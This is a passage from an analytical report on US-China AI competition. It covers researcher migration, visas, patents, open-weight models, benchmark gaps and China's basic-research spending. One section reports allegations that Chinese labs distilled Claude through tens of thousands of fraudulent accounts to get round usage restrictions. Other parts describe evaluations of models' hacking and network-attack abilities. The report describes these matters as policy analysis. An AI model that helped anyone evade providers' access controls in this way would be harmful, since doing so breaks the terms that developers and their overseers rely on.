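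Press reports have misread two of the study's other figures. One is the ratio of Chinese-trained researchers now working in America to American-trained researchers now working in China, which is 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) wrongly presents it as a comparison with people who moved from the United States to China. The ratio leaves out Chinese researchers who studied in America and went home, although they are the main target of China's recruitment.

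America's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China's net loss of 1,729 reflect many years of movement, not just migration in that year. The figures closely match the number of traced authors working in each country minus the number who took their first degree there. America could therefore go on showing a large net gain for years after people stopped arriving.

### How secure China's lead is

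China leads the United States by 6.4 percentage points, based on the more exact shares in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Chance could not produce a gap that large in a random sample of 10,000 people, but the 2025 sample does not appear to be random. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that it consists of authors with full career histories on OpenReview, the website where they submit papers. Researchers write these histories themselves. The two countries would be level if the United States led by just over four points among the roughly 15,400 authors the study did not trace.

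A separate count of the same conference's authors suggests such an error is possible. The Economist found that 51% of the 2025 authors had started their careers in China, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). If that figure is used with the same retention rate, China would employ about 36% of the authors, barely more than the United States.

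The size of the change since 2022 is also uncertain. Sheehan and Zhuang give the 2022 shares as 42% for the United States and 28% for China, which would make the American lead that year 14 points instead of 19. China gains quickly in every version, so the direction of the change is much more certain than the exact year China moved ahead.

America's share has fallen, but its number of researchers appears to have grown. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025. If the traced authors are typical, the number working in the United States rose from roughly 3,000 to 8,800, while the number in China rose from about 600 to 10,400.

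### Why the AI Index seems to disagree

Among the 21 countries covered by data from the company Zeki, the United States has the most AI researchers and developers. Zeki identified 658,000 people who had contributed to AI research, data collections or models, and placed 220,520 of them in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, cites these data to say that the United States has the most "of any country by far". But the list of countries in the appendix to Stanford HAI's report does not include China, so the data cannot show whether the United States has more AI researchers than China.

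These totals depend heavily on definitions. 凤凰网 also cites the research company Digital Science, which counted 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Zeki's American total is almost 16 times as large as Digital Science's, presumably because it includes many people who build AI systems without regularly publishing research.

The AI Index also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. This probably refers to net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures, because Stanford HAI illustrates the claim with a chart of it. Net flow can fall by a much larger percentage than arrivals. For example, if 500 people arrive in a month and 264 leave, the net gain is 236. If arrivals later halve to 250 and departures fall to 224, the net gain is 26, which is 89% lower. Tech.co's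 *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* supports this reading, since it describes a report by Zeki in which arrivals and departures were about equal.

According to Stanford HAI, America's net inflow of AI researchers fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The 2025 figures for all 21 countries are multiples of one twelfth, so they are evidently monthly averages. At 26 a month, the net gain is 312 people a year, which is tiny compared with the 220,520 researchers already in the country.

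The 21 net flows also add up to almost exactly zero, as they would if Zeki recorded only moves among those countries. In that case, the data leave out people who move from China to America. The fall in net flow is therefore evidence about Indians, Canadians and Europeans, but it is little evidence about researchers from China, the largest foreign-trained group in the Carnegie sample.

Other evidence also suggests that researchers are moving less. The Paulson Institute, MacroPolo's parent organisation, found that 42% of top AI researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down from 55% in 2019. According to the institute and MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, a fifth of Indian AI researchers stayed in India in 2022, whereas nearly all had gone abroad in 2019.

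### The staff of frontier labs

Conference authors are a good sample of people who publish, but frontier labs now publish little. OpenAI and Anthropic can hire hundreds of excellent people without changing the NeurIPS figures. Google ranked first among institutions in the 2022 sample, but by 2025 Peking University, Tsinghua and the South Korean university KAIST held the top three places. Google more likely fell because it let its researchers publish less than because it lost good ones.

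The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, studied the 356 researchers credited on seven DeepSeek papers, the most recent from April 2026. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. So a lab at or near the frontier can depend mainly on people who never studied or worked in the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports the study's argument that visa limits and export controls alone can no longer close America's talent gap with China.

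The Hoover study also found that most of the DeepSeek authors who had trained in the United States went home. This is weak evidence of a general return, because the study would probably have missed people who stayed in California to work for companies such as Google. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, in which ten of 100 researchers returned, is a better guide because those researchers were chosen before anyone knew where they would go.

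Less information is available about the American labs. According to an analysis by The Economist, cited by 凤凰网, 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, compared with about 42% among conference authors in the United States. Contributor lists often include engineers and product staff, which may explain part of the gap. At Meta, a leaked list suggested that half of the first members of its superintelligence laboratory came from China. Labs a few miles apart in the Bay Area apparently recruit from quite different groups, a difference that national averages don't show.

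### American visas

California's labs recruit worldwide, but the federal government decides who can enter the country. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy, under which civilian research serves the armed forces. The order exempted undergraduates. By September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. The order remains in force, and Ma wants the government to repeal it.

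The Carnegie Endowment says that visa limits and plentiful jobs in China's AI industry are likely reasons why more Chinese graduates stay at home, but its study cannot separate their effects. Perceived racial profiling was also a deterrent. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

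Limits on students take years to affect labs. A student who starts an American doctorate at 22 might join a lab at 27 or 28, so those kept out by the 2020 order would otherwise be reaching the job market only now.

The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, has become much more expensive. Employers had previously paid a few thousand dollars. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment, initially for one year, on new applications for people outside the country. A year later the administration proposed a fee of $103,265, Stan reports.

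A frontier lab could pay the $100,000 fee introduced in 2025 without much difficulty, but a university hiring a junior researcher on $70,000 a year could not. The fee did not apply to most foreign students who were already in the United States and switched to a work visa there, which is how many lab researchers enter the workforce. People with strong research records can instead apply for an O-1 visa, which has no annual limit and did not carry the fee. The fee is therefore likely to hurt universities and small start-ups more than OpenAI or Google, though the labs will have fewer researchers to hire later if universities train fewer people.

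### China's returnee programmes

For decades, China has paid scientists to come home. Its best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008. The Young Thousand Talents programme followed about two years later for researchers under 40, who usually needed a doctorate and at least three years of research experience abroad. Recruits had to move to China full-time. They received 500,000 yuan (roughly $75,000) for themselves and one to three million yuan for research, and their universities often added housing and more money.

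Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang evaluated the programme in *Science* in 2023. They found that the recruits were generally very good but, as a group, ranked below the most productive young scientists abroad. This is unsurprising, because the top scientists tend to have the best offers where they already are.

Shi and colleagues then compared the recruits' later publications with those of similar scientists who had stayed overseas. The recruits published more, in both leading and lesser journals. Most of the gain was in papers that listed them as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. Larger teams and better funding explained the difference. The programme seems to have worked by letting people run their own laboratories years earlier than they could have in America or Europe.

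The result may not apply to AI labs. A chemist who returns to China with money for ten assistants can produce more papers, but a researcher who wants to train a frontier model needs far more computing power than a three-million-yuan grant can buy. The study also measured publications, and frontier labs often avoid publishing. Because extra funding explains the gain, China might have achieved a similar one by giving the same money to young scientists who had never left.

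American prosecutors began investigating scientists with links to the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018, and China stopped advertising it. Other schemes replaced it, including the Overseas Excellent Young Scientists Fund, which offers similar research grants of one to three million yuan. Reuters reported in 2023 that another programme, Qiming, offered signing bonuses of three to five million yuan, mainly in fields such as semiconductors.

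Chinese companies and officials also try to keep people from leaving. Stan notes that AI and chip firms are giving engineers shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. If such pressure is common, part of China's high retention rate reflects restrictions on researchers rather than their preferences.

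### The K visa

The returnee schemes mostly attract people born in China. To attract foreigners, China introduced the K visa in October 2025. It is for young people with at least a bachelor's degree in science or technology from a recognised institution, and for young researchers and teachers at such institutions. Unlike China's ordinary work visa and the H-1B, it does not require a local employer or an invitation. The published rules did not make clear whether holders could take an ordinary job. Many Chinese graduates, who were struggling to find work, objected to the visa online.

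So far there is little sign that foreign AI researchers are moving to China in large numbers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes weak recruitment despite the new K visa and generous grants. However, it relies on the 30 to 1 ratio, which is based on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2025 in May of that year, five months before the visa existed. The ratio shows how few foreigners China had attracted before then, so it can't be used to judge the visa's effect.

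### Offers from Europe, Britain and Canada

In 2025, after the Trump administration cut research grants and tightened immigration rules, several other governments tried to recruit scientists from the United States. Their largest offers covered all fields of science, not only AI.

| Government | Main offer | Money |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Choose Europe, which includes up to €2 million extra for a leading grant winner who moves to Europe | €500 million for 2025–27 |
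| United Kingdom | Global Talent Fund, which pays for research and relocation at 12 institutions | £54 million over five years |
| Canada | Research chairs, laboratories and posts for younger scientists | C$1.7 billion over about 12 years |

Britain expected its fund to bring in 60 to 80 researchers, or about £770,000 each. Canada hoped to attract more than 1,000, at up to C$1.7 million each. These sums are generous for a university scientist, but a single pay package of $200 million, the lower end of what Meta reportedly offered, would cost more than twice as much as the whole British fund.

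The schemes therefore compete mainly with American universities. A professor who has lost a federal grant might well move to Oxford or Toronto for a secure post and five years of funding. But someone who wants to train the largest models would have little reason to leave San Francisco, because the new post doesn't come with the computers or colleagues they need.

Demand has been high when governments or universities have offered places to skilled workers in the United States. In 2025 Aix-Marseille University in France received nearly 300 applications for about 20 places in a €15 million programme for researchers in America. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to H-1B holders in the United States and reached its limit of 10,000 applications within two days. Applying takes much less commitment than moving, however, and neither scheme was specific to AI.

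According to Stanford HAI, Canada had a strong net inflow of AI researchers and developers around 2020, but in 2025 it had an average net loss of 7.1 a month, or about 85 over the year. Britain had a net gain of about 62. Most of the new money had not yet reached anyone by then, and Canada announced its C$1.7 billion plan only in November 2025.

Europe started from a weak position. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it became slightly more popular with top AI researchers as a place to work between 2022 and 2025, but ETH Zurich and Oxford both dropped out of the list of leading institutions. Europe retains 60% of the top researchers who took their first degree there. Persuading more of them to stay could add as many researchers as recruiting Americans, and they would not need visas.

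## How quickly results reach other countries

A country that fails to attract researchers can still use what they discover. If a method developed in San Francisco reaches Hangzhou six months later, a Chinese hospital or bank loses about half a year. Companies that sell AI models lose more, because their customers can switch to a better model on the day it comes out. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American models sold to the public.

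A French company can pay to use Claude or ChatGPT over the internet about as soon as an American company can, so it benefits from the research almost at once. But it can't see how the model works, and the owner can raise the price or cut off access. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Chinese developers have to reproduce American results or find a way round the ban.

### Papers and patents

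A paper can pass on a whole method, as the Toronto group's did in 2012, but it rarely describes failed attempts, and frontier labs now leave out much more. Competitors can learn that something is possible even from a bare announcement. When OpenAI previewed o1, it did not publish the training method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek still developed its own method within four months and published it, so labs in California could read it.

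Citations show how much inventors in China and the United States use each other's patents. Fang and colleagues calculated, for each country,

p = (citations to the other country's patents ÷ number of those patents) ÷ (citations to domestic patents ÷ number of those patents)

Suppose there are 4 million American patents and 2 million Chinese ones, and Chinese AI inventors cite each group 400 times. Then p is 0.5, because the average American patent gets half as many of these citations as the average Chinese one. If p were 1, the average patent in each group would get the same number.

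From about 2005 to 2023, p rose in both directions between the United States and China, in AI and in other fields. An earlier study of all technologies had found the links between the two countries weakening, but there was no general separation in AI. Chinese AI patents cited American work more heavily than other Chinese patents did, while American AI patents cited Chinese work less heavily than other American patents did. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely more on recent American work than Americans do on Chinese work, especially in algorithms.

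Part of this imbalance may come from the formula, which counts patents of every kind. AI inventors mostly cite AI patents, and in 2014 AI made up 15% of new American patents but 3% of new Chinese ones. An AI inventor in either country would have found more to cite among the American patents. By the end of 2023, AI made up 11% to 12% of all of each country's patents in the study, so this explanation works better for the earlier years.

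### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that companies and governments can customise such models and run them on their own systems. The developer can't take them back. The training data and the failed experiments usually stay with the developer, so a user gets a finished model but not the means to make the next one. (Someone who buys a cake can slice and decorate it without learning how hot the oven was.)

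Running the largest models also takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the chip memory in a server with eight Nvidia H100s.

Open-weight releases now mainly carry results out of China. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) observes that American frontier labs mostly keep their models closed, while China is a major source of open-weight ones. OpenAI did release an open-weight model in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. Epoch AI reports that it scored about 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 tests, and that GPT-5 scored 150. A French developer who wants the strongest open-weight model to build on will therefore probably download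 a Chinese one.

### Returning staff

Researchers who return home can bring tacit knowledge that cannot be downloaded. But few of the Chinese researchers in America have gone back, and what returnees know goes out of date. Yang Zhilin left Carnegie Mellon in 2019 and started Moonshot in 2023, so Yang brought home an education in research rather than a Californian lab's current methods. Someone who left a frontier lab today would know more about such methods but would lose access to the lab's computers and colleagues.

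### Distillation

Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. A lab that wants its model to repair software could pay programmers to write 100,000 worked examples, or it could ask Claude for them and train its own model to give similar answers. Labs often distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors.

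Distillation passes on skill at the kinds of tasks the lab asked the original model about. It does not reveal that model's parameters or how its developer trained it, and copying the model's answers does little to help the lab surpass it.

Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of distilling Claude. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, gives Anthropic's figures of at least 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Anthropic says the Alibaba exchanges came from almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer might make that many, so such accounts may be hard to spot individually.

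These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and SCSP warns that a shrinking gap does not prove that distillation caused it. The timing also suggests that Chinese developers did not need copying on this scale to narrow the gap. On Epoch's index, their models came within about three points of American ones in January 2025, more than a year before the activity Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Smaller-scale copying may still have helped, since OpenAI said at the time that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models.

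Kimi K3's abilities are uneven. Axios reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found that it did poorly at hacking. The task was to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain this weakness. One possible reason is that American models on public sale often refuse to write attacks, so a lab that copies their answers would have few examples.

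### Gaps in scores

Stanford HAI put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. On Arena's scale, that difference predicts how often voters would prefer Claude's answer:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

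Claude would win about 56% of the time, a small but real advantage. The 2.7% figure means much less, because only the differences between scores matter. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any prediction, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%.

Other tests give quite different percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026 and at an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily reported a gap of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

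A change of tests can reverse a ranking. The Korean news article *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026) reported that in October Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within days Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 46 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, and developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen. This may have exposed some overfitting to public tests, but the new index also gives more weight to long scientific and coding tasks, so the drop does not prove that Moonshot had trained its model for the old index.

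### Gaps in months

A lag in months, meaning the time since American models first reached the level that Chinese models have now, is easier to interpret. Epoch AI publishes most of these estimates, including the autumn figures in its *Open-weight models* and an earlier estimate in Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes an American government test, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a result from a separate Artificial Analysis index that tracks progress over time.

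| Period | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, visual reasoning | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
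| October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and an earlier American model | 93 days | EconoTimes |

The comparisons of open-weight and closed models are only a rough guide to how China compares with America. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some strong Chinese models are closed, including the ByteDance model that had the highest Arena score of any Chinese model in March.

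The number of months that a gap in points represents depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Edwards and Emberson found that open-weight models were eight index points, or four months, behind. But Epoch AI calculates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The two figures are consistent if the best models improved unusually fast in early 2026, at about 24 points a year. When American labs speed up, Chinese labs can therefore fall further behind in points while the gap in months stays the same.

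Irregular releases also make the lag harder to measure. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 158 in May, and a Chinese model scores 154 in July. The lag is two months counting from the May model and six from the January one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through the scores, which gives a lag of four months in this example.

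All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. The true lag is

public lag + (months the American lab kept its model private − months the Chinese lab did)

The true gap between American and Chinese labs is probably larger than the lag between their public releases, because American labs can hold models back for longer. They already have stronger models that they have not released, such as the internal Anthropic model behind the 3SUM proof. A Chinese lab trying to catch up has good reason to release its best model quickly.

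### Blocking distillation

American labs' efforts to prevent distillation seem to be slowing at least one Chinese competitor. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which uses an older model a quarter of that size. The company says GLM-5.4 matches much larger models.

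Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if US export controls cut off its overseas computing entirely. Suppose each new Moonshot model matches what American labs had four months earlier. With releases every six months, its lag would grow from four months to ten before the next release, and average seven. With yearly releases, it would grow to 16 months and average ten. China's overall lag would grow by less, because dozens of Chinese companies build models and release them at different times. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives nine months as the upper end of a possible gap.

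### Restricted models and findings

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Governments can also restrict models. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the US government had abruptly withdrawn Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, though Fable later returned to general sale.

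According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could complete a 32-step attack of this kind in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. Limiting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders about three months before some of the same ability appeared in a model that anyone could soon download. Three months is long enough to fix many software flaws if the people responsible hear about them.

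Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, takes longer to repair. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had found weaknesses and told the government about them. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

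Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who shared the 2012 Turing Award, responded in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. Her position conflicts more with the agency's reported request than with the companies' actions, since they restricted the findings but did not announce an end to the research.

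An example from cryptography supports Goldwasser's premise. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a new kind of encryption in 1973. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT invented essentially the same system in 1977. If Chinese models stay less than a year behind, the next rediscovery could take much less than four years.

The companies still have a good reason not to publish a working attack, because criminals could use it at once. But replacing a cryptographic standard takes years. The US government published standards designed to withstand quantum computers in 2024 and aims to finish moving to such methods by 2035. If the new weaknesses affect widely used systems, their operators would need a warning long before a lab elsewhere was likely to find the same flaws.

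## China's investment in basic research

A country that relies on discoveries made abroad has to wait for them, and may never get those that a foreign company or government keeps secret. China's leaders want more discoveries made at home, so they are spending more on basic research. Chinese institutions spent 283 billion yuan (about $42 billion) on it in 2025, 13.3% more than the year before. OpenAI raised nearly three times that much in one funding round in March 2026.

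### Why governments pay for basic research

In 1959 the American economist Richard Nelson argued that companies do too little basic research because its results are hard to predict and are often useful in other industries. Suppose a project would cost a company 10 million yuan, earn it 6 million and earn other companies 30 million. The company will turn the project down, even though the country would gain 26 million.

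Kenneth Arrow, another American economist, pointed out in 1962 that knowledge is also hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what a discovery is worth until they know what it is, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Patents help inventors with this problem, but they don't cover laws of nature.

The same reasoning might lead a government to hold back on basic research. If China pays for a discovery and publishes it, American companies can use it too, so a country that is far behind may do better by copying. But copying works less well for China now that frontier labs publish so little, and it also takes skill. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that companies need to do their own research to make use of other people's, and the same is probably true of countries.

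Subsidies for frontier labs are harder to justify when the labs keep their methods secret, because secrecy lets them keep more of the profit from those methods. Private investors already spend enormous sums on the labs' work. Public money can do more for research that no lab would fund, such as an unfashionable method that might take ten years to work.

### How much China spends

China's total spending on research and development (R&D) was 3.93 trillion yuan in 2025, or 2.80% of GDP, according to 国家统计局's *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026), the statistics bureau's final report for the year. Basic research made up 7.21% of it. Many articles use a lower, provisional figure from March. INP-WealthPk's *China strengthens innovation, industrial upgrading as basic research spending rises 11.1%* (2026) gives the increase as 27.7 billion yuan, which implies a total, in billions of yuan, of

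27.7 ÷ 0.111 + 27.7 = 277

The final total was about 6 billion higher, and the increase was about 33 billion.

The United States devotes about 15% of its R&D to basic research, twice China's share. It also spends more of its income on R&D, so the gap is wider as a share of GDP:

China: 2.80% × 7.21% = 0.20%

United States: about 3.4% × 15% = 0.51%

About half of the difference between 7% and 15% comes from companies. American companies do roughly a third of their country's basic research, while Chinese companies report very little. 央视新闻's *2025年全国共投入研究与试验发展经费突破3.9万亿 保持稳定增长趋势* (2026), a commentary by a statistician at the bureau, attributes 49.9% of the growth in basic research in 2025 to universities and 38.7% to government institutes. That leaves at most 11.4% for companies, or about 3.8 billion yuan. Company spending on basic research grew by 14.2%, so the total was at most about 30 billion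 yuan.

Yet the agency that oversees state-owned companies reports a much larger sum. Xinhua's *China's Central SOEs Expand Basic Research Spending Share* (2026) says that companies owned by the central government alone spent 102.4 billion yuan on basic research in 2025, up from 56.5 billion in 2021. The two agencies must be counting different things. The statistics bureau counts only work with no particular application in view, while the companies may include early research with an obvious use, such as work on power grids. Replacing the bureau's implied figure with the companies' figure would raise basic research to about 9% of China's R&D, still well below the American share.

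China's total R&D spending is second to that of the United States when converted at market exchange rates. Times Higher Education's *China hikes research spending as self-reliance remains priority* (2026) cites Caroline Wagner, an American researcher, who says that China is already ahead by some measures. These measures presumably adjust for lower prices in China, where the same sum pays for more of a scientist's time.

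If China's spending on basic research keeps growing by 13.3% a year and its total R&D spending by 8.2%, as in 2025, basic research will reach 15% of the total in about 16 years.

### The 2026 budget

Those totals include spending by companies, universities and local governments. The central government's own budget for basic research rose by 16.3% in 2026, to 116.9 billion yuan, while its budget for applied research fell by about 13.3%, to 156.9 billion. *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year* (Chen, 2026) reports the finance ministry's explanation for the fall. Applied spending was unusually high in 2025 because the previous five-year plan ended that year, and officials had not yet settled some of the new plan's projects. If this explanation is right, the government did not simply move money from applied to basic research, and the applied budget should recover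 in 2027.

The basic research budget grew by about 16.4 billion yuan. Only about 2.4 billion of that went to the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds peer-reviewed proposals on topics that scientists choose themselves. Most of the rest went to two budget lines, "special" and "other" basic research, which grew by 44.2% and 50.2%. The foundation has more money than before, but its share of the budget fell from 39% to 36%.

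The finance ministry attributes part of the increase to laboratory funding. National laboratories are large state institutes that work on problems the government considers strategic. Some state-owned companies do research with them on AI and quantum communication.

Officials also want grants to last longer. A scientist who needs results within three years to renew a grant has good reason to pick a safe question. Ma (2026), in *China steps up frontier science push with new program*, quotes Long Teng, a vice-minister of science, who promised a better mix of competitive grants and stable long-term support.

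### Ten projects with room to fail

On 29 September 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs more than 100 state research institutes, launched a programme for research at the limits of current science. The first ten projects include attempts to make new chemical elements, build artificial cells and find out what dark matter is. According to *中国科学院启动实施科学前沿极限突破计划* (刘 and 胡, 2026), the academy will set fewer targets in advance, interfere less during the research, and stop judging it only by papers and quick results.

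Tolerating failure is easy to promise at a launch, but that promise will be tested when a project has spent several years and a lot of money without finding anything, and its managers have to decide whether the idea was ambitious or simply poor. Funders who support only successful work will rarely support anything surprising, but excusing every failure would also protect lazy researchers.

The academy's vice-president, Zhou Qi, described the programme as "organised" basic research and as a search for the source of national competitiveness (张, 2026, *“科学前沿极限突破计划”及首批项目发布 引领科研范式变革*). This approach is more directed than letting scientists follow their curiosity. On the same day another vice-minister of science, Zhang Guangjun, said that China would direct research towards demand instead of producing results first and looking for uses later (Xinhua, 2026, *China Focus*). The two announcements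 may leave scientists unsure which priority will guide funding.

AI plays only a supporting role in the academy's programme. Zhou said scientists would use it, along with large shared instruments, to speed up their research. The programme is therefore a poor example of China trying to match Californian AI labs, though it may produce discoveries that matter more in the long run.

### Xi's speech of 30 April 2026

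President Xi Jinping gave the clearest statement of what China's leaders want from basic research in a speech to scientists and officials in Shanghai. The Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* published it in September as *在加强基础研究座谈会上的讲话* (2026). The translator Cowhig (2026) writes in *2026 April/September* that it was the top item on the state television news.

Xi called basic research the source of the whole scientific system and said that China still trailed the leading scientific powers. He said those countries spend 15% to 20% of their R&D money on basic research, compared with just over 7% in China. He asked the government to spend more, and companies and private donors to contribute. He also said that teams should compete for support, with the best receiving it continuously, and that major original projects should get "rolling" support, which presumably means renewing their funding as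 the work advances.

In the speech, Xi complained that some local governments and institutions still neglected basic research, and told them to plant trees so that later generations could enjoy the shade. Officials who expect to move to another post in five years get little credit for research that takes twenty years to produce a discovery.

Xi also criticised cliques and "academic warlords" in Chinese science, and the habit of judging researchers only by their papers, top journals, titles and prizes.

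He mentioned AI only as a tool for other sciences, and called for AI models trained for scientific work. He did not name the United States or California. One of the scientists who spoke before him was Qiao Yu of Pujiang Laboratory, a state AI laboratory in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Cai Qi Attends; Ding Xuexiang Presides* (2026).

AI was much more prominent in a speech Xi gave on 8 July, which the provincial newspaper 湖北日报 (2026) printed in full. He put AI first among the frontier fields in which the state should launch major projects, ahead of quantum technology and the life sciences. He also said the situation was pressing and that China had to seize the opportunity. This sounds more like a reaction to recent progress in AI, but again he did not say whose progress he meant.

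### What China is responding to

China's spending on basic research was rising long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, according to Chinese statistics, which suggests that Californian AI did not cause the country's turn to basic research.

| Year | Event | Basic research as a share of China's R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A 15-year science plan sets a target for R&D of 2.5% of GDP by 2020 | 5.2% |
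| 2017 | A national AI plan aims for world leadership by 2030 | 5.5% |
| 2020 | Xi asks scientists for advice on the next five-year plan | 6.0% |
| 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China | 6.6% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 7.2% |
| 2026 | A new five-year plan sets R&D growth of at least 7% a year | Not yet known |

Basic research's share of China's R&D spending rose by about one percentage point between 2017 and 2021, but by only 0.7 points over the next four years. Spending on basic research grew fastest in 2019 and 2021, by more than 22% in each of those years. Both years came before the release of ChatGPT and the US chip export controls of October 2022.

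China has probably invested in basic research because its leaders have long worried about depending on foreign technology. The 2006 plan already aimed to reduce that dependence. American pressure made the worry more urgent, especially after Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American parts in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. In September 2020, Xi Jinping urged scientists to help make China more self-sufficient and called for more investment in basic research (Xi 2020). Dou Xiankang, the head of the Natural Science Foundation, gives much the same reasons in *切实提升基础研究和原始创新能力*. He argues that China must solve its key technical problems at their source to compete internationally and become self-reliant.

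China's 2017 AI plan is more closely linked to foreign AI. The government published it in July, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen. However, DeepMind had built AlphaGo in London, not California, and the plan covered AI as a technology and an industry, with basic research only one part of it.

China is therefore motivated more by its ambition to become a leading scientific power, and by the United States as a whole, than by California. Californian companies still matter because they design many of the chips that the US government restricts.

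### Reactions to the mathematical results of 2026

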